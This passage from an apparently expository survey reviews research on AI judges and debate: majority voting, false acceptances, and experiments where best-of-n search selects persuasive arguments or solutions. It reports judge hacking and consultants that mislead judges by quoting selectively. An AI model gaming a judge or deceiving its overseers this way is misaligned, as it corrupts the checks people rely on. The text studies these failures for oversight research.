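Wang and colleagues counted a tie as a failure, so accuracy near 50% does not mean that a judge was guessing. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning flaws, most likely because it gave both versions the same mark nearly every time; guessing would have produced some correct answers. Scoring one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws from 37% to 56%, although this method made the judge assess the altered step directly.

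Accuracy fell further when the judges had to pick the original from a set that also held four to seven flawed versions. Every extra candidate was flawed by design, so even a random pick would succeed less often from a larger set. In a real search, some of the extra candidates are good, so this drop in accuracy doesn't show that search makes outputs worse.

### When asking more judges lowers precision

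Iyengar tested majority voting as a remedy for errors that a single judge misses. Each verdict on an answer came from one of eight AI judges, chosen at random, and the system accepted the answer if most of its verdicts were favourable.

Extra verdicts can raise the share of correct answers that the system accepts, and also the share of wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, depends on which rises by the larger factor. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that a single verdict accepts a correct answer and a wrong one, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same chances for a majority of k verdicts. Iyengar proves that, on a given task, k verdicts give lower precision than one exactly when

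Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

Precision can therefore rise even when a majority vote accepts more incorrect answers. In one of Iyengar's constructed cases, 40% of the answers are correct and each verdict accepts a correct answer 60% of the time. A majority vote over a very large number of verdicts accepts all the correct answers. It also increases the share of incorrect answers accepted from 47% to 60%, but precision still rises from 46% to 53%.

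A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already think of an answer. If six of the eight judges accept a wrong answer, it passes 75% of the time on a single random verdict and 95% of the time on a majority of nine. If only two judges accept it, using nine verdicts instead of one reduces its chance of passing from 25% to 5%.

On MATH-500, judges often made the same errors, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Moving from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of about 5%, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a relative increase of under 3%. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in the pool, precision would therefore fall from 64.7% to 64.1%.

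The decline was tiny. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but average precision across problems stayed at 72%, and the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The extra eight verdicts added cost but had no other practical effect.

On GPQA, using nine verdicts instead of one reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and increased the number of correct answers accepted by 7%. More often there, only a minority of the judges accepted a wrong answer, and the others outvoted them. Precision rose on 86% of the questions. The share of questions solved rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 with 64. A developer can't tell in advance which pattern a new set of tasks will follow, and has to measure it on a sample with known answers.

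### Stronger models write more convincing mistakes

A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar used the standard tests from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, as the judge and a more thorough set of tests as ground truth. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, which writes fewer wrong programs overall. Ranking 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by false acceptance rate, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes tend to be near misses.

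Reward models gave a similar result, which a simple change to the pass mark removed. When the pass mark was the same for every answering model, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the wrong maths answers from a model with 70 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. Iyengar then reset the pass mark for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. After that, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had been scoring higher whether they were right or wrong.

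Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answer wins, so such a shift does no harm when best-of-n chooses among one model's answers. The shift matters when someone uses a weaker model's work to set a pass mark and then applies that mark to a stronger model's work. Tests that only pass or fail a program have no pass mark to adjust.

### Answers accepted after many attempts

An answer that a judge accepts on the fifth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one it accepts on the first. When tasks differ in difficulty, a run of rejections is evidence that the task is too hard for the model, and on hard tasks a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong. This is consistent with the formula for accept-or-reject judges, in which the share of accepted answers that are correct doesn't depend on n, because that formula covers one task at a time.

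Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. On easy problems the model is right half the time, so 9% of the accepted solutions are wrong. On hard problems it is right 5% of the time, so 66% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If half of the problems are easy, 21% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are wrong. After four rejections, there is a 93% chance that the problem is hard. If the judge then accepts the fifth attempt, there is a 53% chance that the solution is wrong, although neither the model nor the judge has changed.

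Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove that the risk keeps rising with the number of attempts before the first acceptance if a wrong solution is equally likely to pass on every problem. They then tested this prediction on maths solutions written by the model Qwen3-8B, with up to eight attempts per problem. The automatic checker compared only the final answer with a reference answer, so a solution with bad reasoning could pass if its final answer was right. Three mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from. Two AI judges reviewed 1,000 from each group.

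| Share of accepted solutions found wrong by | Accepted within 2 attempts | Accepted at attempts 3–4 | Accepted at attempts 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7% | 10% | 13% |

With 100 solutions per group, the step from 28% to 35% could easily be chance. The rise from 28% to 49% is hard to explain by chance, and both AI judges found the same trend. In the last group, though, the AI judges found at most half as many errors as the mathematicians did, so a developer who used them to audit the checker would have noticed the problem but badly underestimated it.

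About half of the late acceptances were sound, so extra attempts still help someone who wants to solve as many problems as possible. However, solutions accepted later are less reliable than earlier ones, so extra attempts lower the average reliability of the accepted solutions, even though they don't make the result on any single problem worse. This matters to someone who needs to rely on whatever the checker accepts.

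Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the reference answers with 0 to test how search would respond to a faulty checker. Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution matching one of the false answers 4% of the time with 2 attempts per problem and 28% of the time with 16. The model had no information that the checker would accept 0, but more attempts gave it more chances to end on that answer. This matters most to developers who train models on accepted solutions.

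The effect on training was less clear. With intact reference answers, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 20.7% on five maths tests after training on solutions drawn from 16 attempts, slightly worse than the 21.7% it averaged with 2 attempts. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with 16 attempts, at 57.8% compared with 56.7%. Even with the corrupted references, Llama scored 19.1% after four rounds of training with 16 attempts, compared with 12.7% with 2. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of usable training pairs with only 2 attempts. More search collected more false acceptances, but its benefits sometimes outweighed them.

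### Judging research proposals

Expert opinion is the only ground truth available for research proposals. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges could give proposals scores close to a human panel's average and still fail to preserve the panel's ranking. Landesberg found the same gap with chatbot answers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

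The best AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. A judge that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even this result is at the top of the range expected from luck. The other models Baig and colleagues tested had scores indistinguishable from guessing. Thinking for longer helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but didn't reliably help the others.

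The ground truth is also weak. Before discussion, and without a filter for confidence, researchers agreed 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% on proposals for the same question after discussion and a filter for strong confidence, and it rose further when only large differences in rating were kept. The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time.

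Some of the AI judges' errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs. If a system drafted fifty proposals for a question and kept the one the judge picked, this error would favour proposals that stick to the question over ones that would make better research. Because the test compares only two proposals at a time, it shows how little selection by such a judge could gain, but doesn't measure whether a longer search would do harm.

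The lowest-scoring model that Baig and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers on about 41% of 92 pairs. A judge that consistently preferred the proposals experts like less would choose worse proposals than random selection, but with so few pairs, this model's low score could be due to chance.

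## Experiments that select debate arguments for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, tested whether using best-of-n to select persuasive arguments makes a judge's verdicts worse, as we would expect if persuasive arguments are often false. The search made verdicts worse when the judge heard one side and better when the judge heard two. Khan and colleagues ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, mostly with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which are now old models.

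### Arguing about a story the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues wanted debaters who knew more than the judge. They found that weaker models judged poorly, so they used GPT-4-Turbo in every role and hid information from the judge. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens, while the judge saw only a question about it with two possible answers. One answer was correct, and the other was the wrong answer that earlier readers had rated most plausible. Each question had a clear answer that took some reading to find, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that fewer than half of readers had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story.

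In a debate, each debater defends one answer for three rounds. Both write at the same time, so neither sees the other's latest argument until the next round. They are told to make a case in round one, attack the opponent's case in round two and answer criticism in round three. Consultancy also lasts three rounds, and half of the consultants defend the wrong answer. A debater may write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the arguments total at most 900 words in either format.

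A debater could invent a story that suits its answer. To prevent this, a program compares each marked quotation with the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labels it as verified only if the words match exactly. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations. With an early version of those instructions, the labels had little effect. The judge's accuracy hardly changed when Khan and colleagues relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified. More explicit instructions fixed this.

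For best-of-16, the debater writes 16 arguments in each round of the debate. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which also hasn't read the story, reads each argument next to the dummy reply "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The system keeps the argument that leads this copy to give the debater's answer the highest probability. In one debate, a debater had to argue that the narrator distrusts a character called Gorb. GPT-4-Turbo gave that answer a probability of 99.98% after reading one candidate argument and 95.4% after reading another, so the system ranked the first higher.

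The model that selects the arguments is a proxy for the judge. In the main experiments, it is the same model as the judge with a similar prompt, so the selection is close to a direct search for whatever persuades the judge.

Khan and colleagues designed their experiments to reduce the effect of two of the judge's known systematic errors. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments, and debaters became more persuasive when told to write 200 or 300 words instead of 100. Without word limits, the search would have partly selected for length, a fault that Gao and colleagues suspected in their reward models. AI judges also favoured answers in a particular position, so they judged each debate twice, with the order swapped.

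### Measuring persuasiveness with win rates and Elo

A debater's *win rate* is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, and the win rate is the average over both rounds. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could measure persuasiveness, or select for it, on questions that no person can answer.

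To compare 20 debaters without playing every possible match, Khan and colleagues converted win rates into *Elo ratings*, a system from chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%. The debaters played 40 matches on 291 questions, and Khan and colleagues found the ratings that best predicted the observed win rates. Claude 2.1 without search had a rating of zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, averaged over three AI judges, so it should beat Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time.

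Search made debaters more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo using best-of-16 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo without search 77% of the time. As a debater, GPT-4-Turbo did no better with 32 arguments per round than with 16, although the larger search also used more random sampling, which may have hurt its performance.

Ground truth is used only after these steps, to give each debater two further ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. The gap between them shows how much easier it is for that debater to win when defending the correct answer.

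### Opposite results for debaters and consultants

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Selecting for persuasiveness helped both sides, but helped the correct side more.

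The trend reversed in consultancy. As n increased, consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so search had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers, including by finding deceptive approaches. They didn't test this explanation.

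The same opposite trends appear when the comparison is limited to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with different values of n. This is evidence that the trends don't only reflect differences between models, although the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than the amount of search did. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the judge also raised accuracy in debate, by about four percentage points, and lowered it in consultancy, by up to half a point, though a drop that small could easily be chance.

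The table gives accuracy when all debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. Consultancy barely helped the AI judge. The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 people who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate's lead over consultancy among these people is unlikely to be due to chance.

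These figures can't show how search affected human judges, because everyone in the main human test saw arguments chosen by best-of-16. In a separate test, people judged debates by two less persuasive debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. They were less accurate, as the theory predicts, but the debating models and the questions were also different. Their accuracy was very similar for the two debaters, even though AI judges had rated the debaters 139 points apart. Ratings from AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades people.

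### Judges that took no part in the selection

Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not selected any of the arguments. Both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but both became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This suggests that the search did not only exploit GPT-4-Turbo's peculiarities.

Some of the gain in persuasiveness depended on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the same model without search 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 73% when Claude 2.1 was and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The search may have tailored arguments to GPT-4-Turbo, or GPT-3.5-Turbo may be worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which would pull all win rates measured with it as judge towards 50%.

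Khan and colleagues also selected arguments with GPT-4-Base, a version without the chat training, while keeping GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the link between debater strength and accuracy weakened. If the original search had mainly been finding GPT-4-Turbo's errors, a different selector should have made the verdicts more accurate, so the result counts against that explanation. The evidence is weak, however, because GPT-4-Base was heavily biased towards one answer position and may have been a bad selector for that reason alone.

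### Why an opponent made the difference

The consultants and debaters had the same quotation tool, earlier training and pairs of answers, so none of these alone can explain why search hurt consultancy and helped debate. The obvious remaining difference is the opponent, but the shared conditions probably determine how much an opponent helps.

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to find and present the evidence that a consultant would leave out. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. A judge who sees no contrary evidence can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

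In 67% of failed debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Selecting the best of 16 arguments is a natural way to fix this, which may be why more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts here.

AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and the weaker judges became less accurate after that. In round one, neither debater has seen what the other has written, so most of the benefit seems to come from hearing evidence for both answers rather than from watching one side rebut the other's lie. This differs from the prime-counting example of Irving and colleagues, which depends on repeated rebuttal.

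The selecting model compared every argument with the same dummy reply, so it could favour a misleading argument that a real reply would refute. In the final debate, an opponent with access to the story could answer that argument, but consultancy had no opponent.

Checkable quotations also helped judges reach the right answer. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because it was easier to lie. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, accuracy was higher than with both, so the arguments were, on balance, helping the wrong side. Debaters with best-of-n search used more verified quotations than the same models without it, so search favoured the part that helped the judge. Search might select for something much less useful in a field where evidence is harder to check.

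Honesty training also helped the judge, but this benefit may not last. Models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded, which gave the judge the correct answer without requiring any skill. A model won't concede if it is mistaken about which answer is right or is trying to deceive. Khan and colleagues reworded the prompts to make concessions rarer. They also tuned the debaters for win rate instead of judge accuracy, because conceding improves accuracy but loses debates. They are still unsure whether debate would work with deceptive models.

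Finally, each debate was between two fixed answers, exactly one of them correct. There was always an honest side, and search could change only the arguments. If the programmer from the database example used this method to compare two of the twenty programs, both could have bugs, and the judge might confidently choose a bad one. The experiment measured judge accuracy, so it doesn't show that searching over complete solutions would improve proposer accuracy.

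### Debate without a hidden text

The debaters' only advantage in these experiments was information, which Khan and colleagues list as a limitation. Stronger models may instead differ from their supervisors in reasoning, or know things they can't support with a quotation.

Khan and colleagues also tested debate outside the story task, with discouraging results. When GPT-4 served as both debaters and judge on ten sets of questions, debate did worse than the best single-model method on every set except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Pairing GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't improve the judge's answers either. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. The models also struggled to build a plausible case for the wrong answer on many of these questions, so the debates may not have been a fair test of the method.

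### Related experiments with weaker effects

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used the same kind of hidden-story questions with models based on Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Radhakrishnan made the debaters more persuasive through best-of-n against the judge and through reinforcement learning that rewarded a debater for making the judge more confident in the debater's answer. Each method raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and combining them raised the ratings further.

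The judge's accuracy showed no strong relation to those ratings. This fits poorly with the claim that more persuasive debaters produce better verdicts, since the task was almost the same as Khan's and the search also used a dummy opponent. Radhakrishnan thought the limits of the models were a more likely cause than a problem with debate. The lack of rebuttal rounds is a less likely cause, because extra rounds helped Khan's judges very little.

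The judge's accuracy did rise, from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 held-out questions, when Radhakrishnan trained it on questions with known answers while the debaters were training. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from using the arguments better, not from learning to guess. Both judges changed during training, so this is a different test from searching harder against a fixed judge.

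Kenton and colleagues looked for the effect on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on text questions, with or without a hidden article, and on image questions. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer unaided only when there was a hidden article, and even then the judge did better when it could read the article.

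Choosing the best of four arguments raised the Elo rating of the main debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without significantly changing the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-n is meant to preview the effects of training with less compute. Their search was weaker than Khan and colleagues' search. They used four arguments instead of up to 32, and the debating model chose among them by comparing them with each other. Khan and colleagues had also found a weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy when the selector and judge were different models.

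Kenton and colleagues then compared five debaters of different strength. On questions with a hidden article, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the rise was smaller than in Khan's experiment. On questions without one, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness, and there was little trend in accuracy. They concluded that Khan's result might not carry over reliably to other tasks.

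They also criticise the comparison with consultancy, because consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article and 84% of text questions without one. Judges did well when this choice was right and badly when it was wrong. When an opponent argued against the same choices, judges caught many more of the wrong ones but also rejected some correct ones. For someone mainly worried about judges accepting wrong answers, this is better evidence for debate than the comparison with forced consultancy.

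An opponent still can't help a judge who doesn't follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11, the judge made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning.

### When a critic gives the judge something to use

Two studies from 2026 use much newer models. Neither varies persuasiveness through best-of-n in its main experiments, so they can show when an opponent helps a judge but not whether selecting more persuasive arguments still improves verdicts.

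*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the hidden text and the forced positions. A proposer writes its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition is open consultancy.

Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate improved this score in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gains were 14.0 points for Qwen3.5-122B with a smaller Qwen judge, 14.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the change was too small to distinguish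 from zero.

Elasky and colleagues think two conditions separate the successes from the failures. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. It isn't enough that checking is easier for a model than solving, since this was true in all five pairings.

The second condition comes from a review of transcripts. The judge gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in 31% when a critic was present. With a critic, it tended to report the objection as one party's opinion instead of working out whether it was true. In the successful pairings, judges checked for themselves in at least 88% of their correct verdicts in both full debate and consultancy.

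Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in the three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the data can't show which matters more. The successes were also the most capable pairings. A further test supports the condition about the critic's advantage. When they replaced the smaller Qwen judge with the same model that was debating, debate's gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge was much better without a critic but no better with one.

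In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Almost all of this improvement came from the critic's opening message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

These findings suggest that selecting for persuasiveness could fail because best-of-n can make a critic's case more convincing without making the critic better at recognising wrong solutions. A judge that checks each claim might still benefit if the search turns up a concrete counterexample, but one that only weighs opinions could end up following whichever side writes better. Elasky and colleagues didn't test this, and doing so would require an experiment that varies the search and the judge's checking separately.

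### Human judges and weaker AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the people began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

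In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The improvement in debate is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group and finished only nine points above it. Human judges in Khan's experiment reached 88%, but they saw verified quotations from a text that settled the question. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no such text, which probably explains part of the difference, though the participants and topics also differed.

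Results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, so debate tended to move it further towards the belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues told the judges to argue from an assigned perspective but also to change their minds for good reasons. Some of these differences may come from how each model handled that conflict.

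Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, but a judge can't know what happens in a story it hasn't read. That would explain why debate helped Khan's AI judge so much more, since that judge started at 48%. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 still improved when it already knew most of the answers.

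## Experiments that vary the strength of search on each side of a debate

Khan and colleagues used best-of-n to choose arguments for answers fixed in advance, and each debater argued against a copy of itself, so both sides grew stronger together. In July 2026 Arcadia Alignment reported experiments that search over whole solutions instead, with separate settings for how hard the proposer and the critic search. This makes it possible to measure the proposer's accuracy and test whether a critic has to search hard to be useful. An image experiment from August 2026 varied the search on each side in a similar way. In both the Arcadia and image experiments, an opponent reduced judge hacking, but averaging the judge's scores seems to have provided much of the same protection.

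### Choosing the solution that survives criticism

Arcadia's method, *nested best-of-n*, puts a search for critiques inside a search for solutions:

1. The proposer writes a pool of solutions to one question.
2. The critic writes a pool of critiques of each solution, all arguing that it is wrong.
3. The judge reads every solution together with each of its critiques and scores how likely the solution is to be correct.
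4. For each solution, the critic picks the critique that leads to the lowest score.
5. The proposer picks the solution whose score is highest after that critique.

Suppose the coding model writes two programs to merge the customer databases. Program A is correct, and program B deletes every customer whose name contains an accent.

| | Score without a critic | Score with critique 1 | Score with critique 2 | Lowest score |
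|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Program B (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the judge would choose B. The first critique of B is a vague complaint about its style, and the second is that a customer called Zoë would disappear. The critic picks the second, which leaves B with a score of 0.10. The strongest attack on A leaves it with 0.60, so the proposer picks A.

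In practice Arcadia wanted to adjust how hard each side searches, so it didn't always take the extreme score. It generated 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each, then calculated how often each one would win if n of them were drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one is selected 18% of the time at n = 10 and 33% at n = 20. The same pool can therefore be used for every n without more model calls, but at large n the result depends heavily on a few solutions and becomes noisier.

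The same formula applies to critiques, with the ranking reversed. If the critic doesn't search, every critique counts equally, and a solution's score is its average over all 50. In the small example, these averages are 0.625 for A and 0.475 for B, so A would win even without a search for the strongest critique.

Arcadia also tested a rebuttal round, in which the proposer wrote 20 replies to each critique. With this round, each question took about 52,500 proposer and critic calls and cost roughly $500, which helps explain why the experiments covered so few questions.

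### Results on programs, puzzles and proofs

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic, with its reasoning mode turned off to save money, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as judge. The judge answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution was correct, and the score was the probability it assigned to "yes".

Ten of the 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The rest were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from example grids of coloured squares, and miniF2F theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, so that selection had room to improve the result.

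| | LiveCodeBench | ARC-AGI-1 | miniF2F (Lean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching against the judge alone | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose about 20 points | Signs of judge hacking |
| Adding a critic | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose |
| Adding a rebuttal | Accuracy rose further | Accuracy rose further | Accuracy fell |
| Searching for stronger critiques | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
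| Debate compared with extra thinking | Debate did better | Debate did better | Extra thinking did better |

As n rose from 1 to 20 on LiveCodeBench, the solutions selected by the judge alone scored higher but were less often correct. This is judge hacking, and it appeared with far fewer candidates than the hundreds or thousands used in the reward-model experiments. On ARC-AGI, the same judge and amount of search produced a large improvement. A developer who had tested the judge only on these puzzles would not have known that more search made its selections worse on programs.

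The critic lowered the judge's scores and raised proposer accuracy on LiveCodeBench and Lean, as one would hope if the judge had been overrating wrong solutions. On Lean, however, the rebuttal made the judge more favourable, and the chosen proofs were correct less often. Arcadia's instructions forbade the proposer from conceding. A judge that can't run the proof checker may have no good way to test a confident reply that a disputed step is valid, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

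Critiques and rebuttals also add computation, which alone could explain the higher accuracy. To control for this, Arcadia had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. The extra thinking improved the solutions on all three tasks, but searching against the judge alone still caused overfitting on two of them. Debate did better than extra thinking on programs and puzzles but worse on Lean, so a developer with a fixed compute budget for Lean proofs should probably use it to give the proposer more thinking.

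The judge that answered in one word was also weak. When Arcadia let it reason first on LiveCodeBench and took eight verdicts per transcript, its accuracy rose without a critic but barely changed in the other conditions. Some of the judge hacking may have come from making the judge answer without reasoning first. Still, Sonnet's critiques helped more than extra reasoning by the judge.

Twenty-eight questions are too few to estimate how often any of this happens. In a set of ten, accuracy changes by ten points if one question goes from always right to always wrong. Arcadia repeated the comparison on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The general pattern was the same, and rebuttals helped more on ARC-AGI. Results were also similar with other proposers and judges. These checks make it less likely that the pattern comes from one model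 or from the choice of hard questions, but they cover the same three kinds of task.

Arcadia's finding that rebuttals help conflicts with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a solution, one critique and a verdict are enough. *When does debate help a weak judge?* added maths results in which their strongest Qwen pairing scored 0.69 with full debate and 0.71 without rebuttals. But Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts, while Arcadia measured which solution won. Arcadia's critic, unlike theirs, also had to attack correct solutions, so it probably raised more false objections. A rebuttal helps a proposer more when there are false objections to answer.

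### Averaging critiques or picking the harshest

Arcadia compared critics that used best-of-10 with critics that didn't search, and proposer accuracy hardly changed. A stronger search for critiques should have helped if debate works because an opponent finds the flaw hidden in a dishonest solution.

Arcadia estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions, solutions and critiques, and could not rule out a small benefit from critic search. A weak critic search can't change the ranking of solutions much, and a strong one relies on so few critiques that the estimate becomes noisy. In some conditions, critics had already brought accuracy close to its maximum, which left little to improve. Arcadia suggests testing harder questions, or searching over so many solutions that an ordinary critic no longer prevents judge hacking.

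The effect also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. Searching for critiques helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, and Arcadia attributes this to stronger critiques containing numerical counterexamples. It hurt on another problem, where the critic never found a working counterexample. Even in its strongest critique, the critic presented a "concrete failing case" and then conceded that the program handled it correctly.

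One of Arcadia's examples of a successful counterexample contains an error. The problem asks for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with several equal branches. Sonnet's solution used a formula that fitted the sample case but was wrong in general. A weak critique calculated 6 steps for a tree with two branches of length one, which matched the formula, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. A stronger critique miscalculated the answer for the same tree as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the score fell to 0.

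The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one tip, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other tip takes three more steps on average. The judge was right that the formula was wrong, but the arithmetic that persuaded it was also wrong. A search for low scores can select a confident miscalculation as easily as a sound objection.

A follow-up to the Arcadia results separates the effect of averaging the judge's score over extra critiques from the effect of searching for the critique that lowers the score most. Averaging had a large effect, while searching added very little except on LiveCodeBench when the proposer could reply. This explains much of the original null result, since the judge's score was already averaged over 50 critiques for the critic that "didn't search".

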